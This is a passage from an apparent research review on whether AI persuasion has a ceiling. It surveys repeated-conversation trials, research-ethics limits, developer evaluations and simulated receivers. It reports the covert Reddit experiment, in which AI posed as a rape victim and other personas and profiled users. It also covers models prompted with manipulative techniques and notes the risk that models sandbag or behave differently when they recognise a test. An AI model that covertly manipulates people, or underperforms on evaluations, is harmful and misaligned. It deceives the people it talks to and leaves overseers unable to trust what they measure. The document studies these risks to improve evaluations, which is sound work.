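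In one result from Kirk and colleagues, persuasion appears to accumulate over repeated conversations. After a month of conversations, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the AI believed more strongly that AI is really conscious than people who used relationship-avoiding versions, by 4.9 points. Among people who had a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. The researchers conclude that this change requires repeated interaction. But the effect of the single conversation had a month to fade before the survey, while the daily users had only just stopped. One conversation on the last day might have produced the same 4.9 points. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not randomise who had one conversation and who had a month of them.

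Repeated exposure may change how people respond to the AI without changing how well they judge items alone. In a four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), the AI consistently corrected people's mistakes about misinformation, and its influence may have grown. But when people judged new items without help after using it, their accuracy fell from week to week. Fatigue could explain part of that decline. If the AI's influence did grow, people may have been learning to rely on it rather than retaining what it taught them, and that influence might disappear when they stop using it.

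None of these studies shows whether political persuasion accumulates. The Italian study had no control group, and the eight-week trial of secret persuasion did not control how often the policy came up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used five short conversations, but held them all in one session and measured belief immediately, so any effect had no time to fade.

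### The missing trial

Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound persuasion. In the simplest useful study, each participant has two conversations a month apart, and each conversation is randomly assigned to be persuasive or neutral. This creates four groups, all of which rate the car charge after the second conversation. If the earlier figures hold, people who had only the first persuasive conversation will score 5.2 pp higher than those who had two neutral ones, and people who had only the second will score 12.9 pp higher. If the two effects simply add, people who had both persuasive conversations will score 18.1 pp higher. The trial measures the decay and the second effect directly, so this prediction doesn't depend on a formula for forgetting.

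If the group persuaded twice reaches only 15.1 pp, the shortfall of 3 pp is an interaction. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 5,600 people to finish the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would have to recruit about 8,100 people if 69% finish, as in the ten-month follow-up, or about 19,000 at the Italian study's completion rate.

A larger trial would randomise people to one, two, four or eight conversations, at intervals of a week or a month. The neutral groups need the same schedule, so that boredom and repeated surveys affect everyone equally. Some people should have their only persuasive conversation at the end, which would fix the timing problem in the companionship study. For at least a random half of participants, the persuader should have new arguments for each conversation. If new arguments restore the full effect, the earlier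 shortfall came from repeating arguments.

Researchers should also stop some participants after two or four conversations and follow them for a year, because retention measured after one conversation may not apply to an opinion that someone has defended four times. If people who stop after four conversations lose their new opinion as quickly as people who stop after one, repetition has only restored an effect that keeps fading. If they lose it more slowly, the totals in the table are too low.

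Finally, the trial should test each number of conversations with both weaker and stronger models. Suppose one conversation has an effect of 6 pp with an older model and 13 pp with the newest. If both effects level off at 20 pp after enough conversations, the older model took longer to reach the same limit, and an even stronger model would probably reach it sooner but not exceed it. If they level off at 12 and 26 pp, people have not reached a common limit, and better models would still increase lasting change. Researchers could interpret either result only after checking that the scale left room for further change and that people were still reading by the eighth conversation.

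## What research ethics allows to be tested

A year of chatbot conversations about a car charge would do participants little harm, but no ethics committee would approve the same trial with a chatbot that urged people to hand over their savings or cut off their families. Persuaders outside research do make such requests, and a ceiling on persuasion might appear only when the request is that extreme.

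### What the rules require

At most universities, an ethics committee reviews experiments on people before they begin. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers applying to one such committee, sets out fairly typical rules. Participants must agree to take part after learning enough about the study. Online, they can agree by clicking on a statement, but continuing with the survey doesn't count. Researchers who deceive participants must debrief them as soon as data collection ends, explaining the deception and its purpose. If they collected data covertly, they also need each person's written consent afterwards to use it.

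Ethics committees also weigh risks against benefits. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may go without prior consent only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge gained justifies it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

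Together these rules keep several conditions out of persuasion experiments.

| Condition | Why a committee would object | Closest permitted test |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | The possible loss outweighs the benefit of the research | Giving away part of a small bonus |
| Vulnerable people | They may not be able to consent freely or recover from harm | Adult volunteers, often after screening |
| Threats | Fear is a harm, and participants must feel free to leave | Asking people to imagine a threat |
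| Isolation | Participants must be free to ask others for advice | A short private chat |
| Long emotional dependence | Ending the relationship may hurt people | A month with a companion chatbot |
| Lasting harm | Researchers must correct the harm they cause | A false belief that lasts a few minutes |

Excluding vulnerable people from a study can make persuasion appear to level off when it is still rising. Suppose an older model moves everyone by 10 points, while the newest moves most people by 10 points and a vulnerable 6% by 80. The average effect has risen from 10 to 14.2 points, but a study that screens out the vulnerable group would measure 10 points for both models.

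The right to withdraw data can have a similar effect. Suppose a covert persuader moves 100 people by 60 points and another 900 by 5, an average of 10.5. If half of the 100 withdraw their data out of embarrassment, the average among the rest is (50 × 60 + 900 × 5) / 950, or 7.9 points. Researchers should at least report how many people in each group withdrew, so that readers can judge how large this error might be.

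Debriefing makes it hard to measure how long a false belief would last. If researchers correct the belief the same day, a survey a month later also measures the effect of the correction, but waiting until after the survey leaves people misinformed for a month.

A committee may also demand more precautions for a more persuasive model. If it allows 45 minutes with an older model and only 15 with the newest, the two might have equal effects only because of the time limit. A fair comparison needs the same precautions for every model, so researchers have to test even the weakest model under the strictest ones.

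### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The researchers posted AI-written comments, although the forum bans undisclosed AI.

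The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told members about it in April, in an announcement listed in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). They reported that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model had first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

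The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), reports that replies using this personal information won a delta 18% of the time, and replies using only the post itself won one 17% of the time. Replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas won one 9% of the time, and human comments did so about 3% of the time.

Two of the researchers' choices weaken the comparison with humans. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, and the researchers used the one that another model ranked highest. They also excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, its success rate would have been 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

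These results provide little evidence about a ceiling set by receivers. Posters had invited challenges to their views, and they could award a delta for a slight change of view as well as a complete reversal. Four fifths of posters gave the AI no delta, but a different reply might have persuaded some of them.

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports the researchers' argument that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. This concern is reasonable, but everyone in their experiment was unaware, so the experiment can't show how much difference awareness makes. Measuring that would take a comparison group of people who knew about the attempts.

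Many researchers condemned the study. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. If they don't, the experiment has changed the receivers it was meant to study. Hurst said the study should have needed the moderators' permission, just as a study in a school needs the school's. The moderators told members they would have refused.

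According to the draft, the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. But by the university's account, reported in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee. The committee's 2025 guide still lets researchers register several studies together before settling every detail, and decide for themselves whether a later change needs a new application.

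It was also unclear who was responsible. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible. But the committee's chair had told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

The chair also told them that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Copies of the draft still circulate, but its figures have not been peer reviewed, and other teams can't reanalyse the data.

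### Safer substitutes

Researchers can reduce the risk by having the AI argue for something true or harmless. But an AI arguing for a true claim usually has better evidence, so a limit on how far it can move people may not apply to an AI arguing for a false one. Testing harmless positions can make the estimated limit too high or too low, because people may change their minds easily about a matter that hardly affects them, or the AI may have few arguments to use.

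Using small sums of money limits what participants can lose. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their £1 donation as low-stakes. Their AI raised the average gift by about 21p, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether it could persuade someone to give away £2,000. Even a much larger bonus would differ from savings, because participants would have only just received it.

Another option is to ask people to consent to possible deception. In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that information in the study might not be accurate. This statement resembles the warnings that cut persuasion by 48% in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand. If it had the same effect, the 13.6-point rise in belief that Costello and colleagues measured would have been about 26 points without it. Its effect was probably much smaller, since it was more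 general than the warnings and came before a long series of other questions.

Researchers could make people less wary by asking for consent weeks before the study. Members of a survey panel might consent to studies over the next three months, knowing that some may mislead them but not which ones. The eight-week trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla shows that researchers can hide persuasion from people who have joined a study, at least when it concerns an economic policy.

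### Inducing false beliefs and correcting them

Costello and colleagues went further than most researchers by having an AI argue for conspiracy theories that were nearly all false. MIT's ethics committee judged the studies exempt from full review. Afterwards, everyone the AI had tried to convince of a theory read that it might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then had a second conversation, in which a new copy of the model read the whole transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim.

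| Persuader | Change after persuasion | Change during correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

The changes don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated them separately. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction.

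On average, participants left less convinced of the theory than when they arrived, which is a strong defence of the design but doesn't show that the correction removed every effect of the lies. When the standard model only argued against a theory, belief fell by 12.9 points, about 10 points more than the overall fall among people it had first misled. Some effect of the lies may have remained, or the second conversation may have been less persuasive because it addressed only particular claims.

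The first conversation also made people more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but the rating after the correction covered only the theory they had discussed. Participants gave that rating straight away, so it is unclear whether the correction lasted. They may also have felt they ought to report less belief after learning the AI had misled them. A later survey, run under another name and covering many theories, would help with all three problems.

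The precautions limit what these experiments can show about a ceiling. Costello and colleagues accepted only people whose belief in a theory was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Undecided people may be easier to move, so the average effect could be larger than it would be among the general public. The experiments provide no evidence of how far an AI could move firm sceptics. The typical conversation with GPT-4o also lasted under six minutes.

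The researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories, so they asked participants in the last experiment to write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Claude's and Grok's arguments for a theory each raised that share by only about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Both models had raised belief by more than 20 points on the rating scale, so persuasion may have a lower ceiling for what people will say in public than for what they will believe. But nobody risked their reputation by actually posting, so the experiment can't establish where the ceiling for public statements is.

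### Extreme cases outside experiments

Much stronger effects occur outside research. Some victims of fraud send their life savings to people they have met only online, and some people's delusions have grown during long conversations with chatbots. These cases are good evidence that words on a screen can change a life.

Known severe cases don't establish how common such cases are. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. Suppose 300 million people use one and 300 severe cases become known. The rate of known cases would be one per million users, but if only one case in a hundred comes to light, the true rate would be one in 10,000.

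They also don't provide a comparison. Delusions develop without chatbots too, and people who are becoming ill may start to use chatbots more. The cause is clearer in fraud, because victims send the money after contact with the fraudster. But fraudsters try many people and concentrate on those who respond, so their victims show what can happen to the most receptive people. If a newer chatbot is involved in more cases than an older one, it may simply have more users.

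Researchers could learn more by randomising who gets a safeguard instead of who is exposed to harm. A chatbot company that has to introduce a safeguard gradually could give it to a random half of users first and compare the number of severe cases in the two halves. Without exposing anyone to extra danger, this would show how many cases the safeguard prevents. If the company already knew that the safeguard worked and could give it to everyone at once, delaying it for half of them would be hard to justify.

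A large effect in a safe experiment can refute a lower proposed ceiling, even though researchers can't ethically test harsher methods, because those methods would only add to what a persuader could try. But a plateau at 15 points in such an experiment wouldn't show that months of dependence or a serious threat could achieve no more. The ethical limits on the persuader may have kept the effect below the most that receivers could be persuaded.

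### Transcripts that researchers can't share

Ethical concerns also affect what researchers publish. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example transcripts from their 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which supported the work, has a policy that bars them from sharing the rest with third parties. They explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that anyone with transcripts labelled by how far each person's views moved could use them to train persuasion models.

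Misuse is a realistic risk because, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a reward model trained on conversations labelled this way made chatbots more persuasive.

The policy makes the research harder to check. Other researchers can reproduce the main results from the data that Hackenburg and colleagues released, which include measures computed from the transcripts. But they can't count the factual claims in each conversation again, and the number of claims is the leading explanation for the AI's advantage. They also can't look for something nobody measured at the time, such as whether the AI answered each person's main objection. The policy most limits comparisons over several years. If a better claim counter appears in 2028, outsiders can apply it to their own new conversations but not to the old ones.

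Costello and colleagues, by contrast, put the conversations from their first experiment online for anyone to browse. AISI could reduce the drawbacks of withholding its transcripts by running other researchers' code on them and returning only totals and averages. It would have to check those results for personal data, and outsiders still could not read the conversations.

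## Persuasion evaluations run by AI developers

AI companies can test models that nobody else has access to. They usually report the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities and risks. If a system card reports that a new model is no more persuasive than the last one, persuasion may have stopped improving. But the company may also have tested too few people, compared the model with something that was itself persuasive, prompted it poorly, or counted its refusals as failures. It also matters which version the company tested, since a model can change between an early test and its release.

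### Early tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated it again. The 56 claims were about subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. Among both small and large models, each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. Human-written arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant.

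Anthropic's human writers were not experts, so matching them revealed little about how far readers could be moved, or whether models were approaching a limit at about the human level. The company also averaged the results of four prompts, which measures a model's typical performance rather than its best. The most persuasive prompt overall was the one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Two years after that study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised far more money than professional canvassers in the donation contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues.

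Anthropic's control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. This suggests people weren't answering at random, but it doesn't rule out demand effects on policy questions, where participants can agree out of politeness without saying anything absurd.

OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes a test based on r/changemyview, the forum where the covert Reddit experiment later took place. OpenAI had models reply to existing posts, then asked human raters to score how persuasive each reply seemed, with human and AI replies shuffled together. The AI replies beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80–90% of the time, but the raters were not the people the replies were meant to persuade.

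A ranking against humans also flattens as models improve, even if they improve at a steady rate. Suppose the persuasiveness of human replies follows a bell curve, and the first model's replies follow the same curve. The model then beats a random human reply 50% of the time. If each of the next three models improves by 1.5 standard deviations over the one before, they win 86%, 98% and 99.9% of the time. The first improvement raises the win rate by 36 percentage points, and the last, which is just as large, raises it by about 2.

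In another OpenAI test, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had been told it had $100. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, and that one of its strategies was to ask for just two or three dollars. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much money a model could extract. Because the target was a model, it is also no evidence of how much a person would have paid.

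### What the companies track

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for monitoring severe risks, made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories. A model reached "medium" risk if it was about as persuasive as typical human-written material. It reached "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this policy with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose three tracked categories don't include persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These steps may reduce harm, but they don't measure how much a model can change people's views. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that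 OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating persuasion, although its recent models had already reached the medium level.

Google DeepMind still has a threshold for what it calls harmful manipulation. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The company doesn't quantify "substantially" and describes the threshold as exploratory. It also sets lower alert thresholds to warn that a model might cross the main one before its next assessment.

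xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. For Google's later Gemini 4 Argon, Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quotes the company's summary of its safety tests. Google couldn't rule out that the model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological risks and evading human oversight. Manipulation is not on that list, but a model can become considerably more persuasive and still be far from a threshold for severe harm.

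Thresholds based on human performance are even less useful for finding a ceiling. Suppose canvassers have an effect of 7 pp, and a company tests only whether its models do better. Three successive models with effects of 8, 12 and 12 pp would all beat the canvassers, and so would three with effects of 8, 12 and 16 pp. The company would report the same result for both series, although only the first has levelled off. If a model does worse than the canvassers, their results show that receivers can be moved further.

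OpenAI's "critical" level depended more on receivers, because no model could reach it if most people would never act against their interests. But a model could also fall short because it lacked skill, so a series of models below that level would not prove that receivers set a ceiling.

### Successive Gemini models on one protocol

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments for or against the same position. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results were not close to the alert thresholds.

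A ceiling study needs to test successive models in the same way, as this test did, but the test was too small to establish a plateau. If the 421 people who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the two models, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in petition signing only if that difference was at least about 13 percentage points. In a larger study the following year, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the cards on petitions was 5 to 7 points. The smaller test could have detected a large jump in persuasion, which may be enough for a safety warning, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the model's lead.

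Outside testers also sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism. They checked whether its answers were harmful but did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

The larger study, by Akbulut and colleagues, is the most detailed persuasion evaluation from a developer. Participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a policy such as live facial recognition by police, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safer and one riskier, or chose between two fictional supplements for a problem such as poor sleep.

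About a third of participants read one-sided cards. Another third had at least five exchanges with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal but had been told not to deceive them or invent information. The rest talked to a version told to pursue the goal with manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows how many participants who started on the opposite side switched to the side the cards or the AI favoured.

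| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

These differences understate the AI's persuasive effect as it is usually measured, against a neutral conversation, because the cards were persuasive too. If 10% of people would have switched sides on policy after a neutral conversation, the AI's effects would be 36 and 39 percentage points, rather than the 14 and 18 points by which it beat the cards. The comparison is least favourable to the AI on health, where the cards were reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive.

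The large effect on investments doesn't show that the ceiling on persuasion is high for financial decisions, because participants had formed their initial preference minutes earlier, from a short description of two funds they had never heard of. A chatbot might have much more trouble persuading someone to sell shares they had chosen and held for years.

The researchers also had another language model check each AI reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI that only had a hidden goal. Yet the share of people who switched sides was only 3 percentage points higher with the AI told to manipulate, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 9 points. Manipulating more than three times as often may therefore have had no effect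 on how many people switched sides, or a moderate one.

People changed their minds less often when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Appeals to guilt may have backfired, or the AI may have used them mainly when someone was already resisting. Only randomly assigning each technique would separate these explanations. The counts of techniques are also uncertain, because the model that checked the replies for them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

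Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing belief but more likely to agree to take action. A plateau among British volunteers, such as those in the 2025 test, might therefore not appear in other countries.

### Refusals and weak prompts

Telling the AI to manipulate helped it strengthen participants' existing preferences on both investments and health, but the share who switched sides clearly rose only for health, from 41% to 55%. Manipulation may not explain that rise. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical subjects made the AI stick closely to the information in its instructions, and participants found it repetitive. When told to manipulate, it seemed more knowledgeable, scoring 3.3 out of 5 instead of 2.8. The stronger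 instruction may have partly overcome the AI's caution and made it a better conversationalist.

Safety training can make a more capable model look less persuasive. Suppose an older model always follows the instruction to persuade and has an effect of 10 percentage points. The newest model has an effect of 15 points when it complies, but it refuses in 40% of conversations, where it has no effect. Its average effect is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, so persuasion appears to have peaked. That average correctly describes the model's effect on people who use it as released. To look for a ceiling, researchers need the effect when the model complies, preferably measured with a version that doesn't refuse. They can't get it simply by dropping the conversations in which the model refused, because it may refuse more often with people who are easy to persuade, such as those who seem vulnerable.

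A model might also hold back without refusing. OpenAI lists sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, among the risks it is researching. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is being tested, with mixed evidence on how much this affects its behaviour. A model might easily recognise a persuasion test that has a fixed format and an obvious hidden goal. Researchers could check whether this changes the results by making some test conversations look like ordinary use and comparing them with the rest.

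Even a fully cooperative model needs good elicitation. Google DeepMind's framework calls for tools, extra computing time and other additions that outsiders might use to improve a model's performance. In the 2025 test, however, the company relied on a prompt that offered manipulative techniques. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than many alternatives, so the company's prompt may not be the best way to make a model persuasive. A fairer test of a ceiling would compare several prompts and include a version of the model trained specifically to persuade.

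Testing only the standard version of a model could also miss persuasive ability added when customers train it further. Experiments by Dalmiere and colleagues showed how much such training can add. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose.

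### Simulated receivers

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a simulated receiver, an AI model that plays the person being persuaded. It can have a thousand conversations overnight, and researchers can expose it to threats or months of emotional pressure that no ethics committee would allow with people. But a ceiling found this way is a limit of the model playing the receiver, and researchers have to check it against results from people to learn whether humans have the same limit.

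The choice of model used to simulate a human receiver can greatly change the result. In *Persuade Me If You Can* (Bozdag and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to persuade each other, and GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3 70B. The same persuader could therefore seem to reach a ceiling with one simulated receiver but not with the other.

Researchers can accidentally create a persuasion ceiling through the instructions they give simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues told some of their simulated participants to accept the assistant's advice readily and others to challenge it. They used these conversations to study how often the AI tried to manipulate. If they had measured persuasion instead, the instruction to challenge advice could have produced a plateau caused only by the prompt.

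The persuader also behaves differently with simulated receivers. When told to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones. Without that instruction, the rate was 22.3% with simulated participants and 8.8% with real ones. The simulated conversations ranked the two conditions correctly but greatly overstated how often manipulation occurred.

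When Anthropic tried to replace human readers with models in 2024, the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. The company suggested that models may favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read. Newer models may be better stand-ins, but the automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared in 2026 still gave conflicting results about which models were most persuasive.

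A persuader trained on simulated receivers may also learn tactics that don't work on people. *ToMAP* (Han and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to anticipate a simulated receiver's objections. The model outperformed much larger ones, including GPT-4o, by 39% in relative terms at persuading other language models. It may have learned something general about answering objections, which would also work on people, or it may have learned to exploit habits that language models share, such as giving in after a polite reply to each objection. Finding out which requires an experiment with people.

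To validate a simulated receiver, researchers could test ten persuaders on both people and the simulation, adjust the simulation using the results for six, and see whether it predicts the effects of the other four. Those four should include the strongest models, because a ceiling study relies most on predictions of large effects, and a simulation that is accurate for effects between 4 and 10 percentage points might still fail at 15.

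Even a poor simulation can help with elicitation. Researchers could try 200 prompts on simulated receivers and test the best five on people. If one of the five moves people by 16 pp, it refutes a proposed ceiling of 12 pp, regardless of how researchers found the prompt. If none exceeds 12 pp, the simulation may have ranked the wrong prompts highest.

### What only developers can contribute

Developers have models stronger than any the public can use. Testing these would show how persuasion changes with capability beyond the range outside researchers can study, and could reveal an increase in persuasiveness before release. Developers also have versions from before safety training, which rarely refuse. Testing one of these and the released version on the same people would show how much of an apparent plateau comes from refusals, though imperfectly, because the two versions may differ in other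 ways.

AI developers would contribute most by running one unchanged protocol on a long series of new models. Each test would use the same topics, time limit, outcome questions and type of receiver, and include a neutral control group. Outside researchers often can't retest old models alongside new ones because companies withdraw them, but developers can keep copies.

The cost would be modest. If ratings have a residual standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two models takes about 1,570 people per model, or about £8,000 per model at £5 a person. Showing that two models are equivalent to within 1 percentage point would take about 6,900 people per model, or about £35,000 per model.

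Outside evaluators should run these tests, because a developer has a commercial reason to choose a prompt or sample that makes its model look safe. They could work on the company's servers, so that a version of the model without refusals never leaves the company's control. They should choose the topics and keep some of them secret, to stop the company from training its model to behave differently on the test. The company should also agree beforehand to let them publish every result. Otherwise it could withhold results for more persuasive models, and the published results would appear to plateau.
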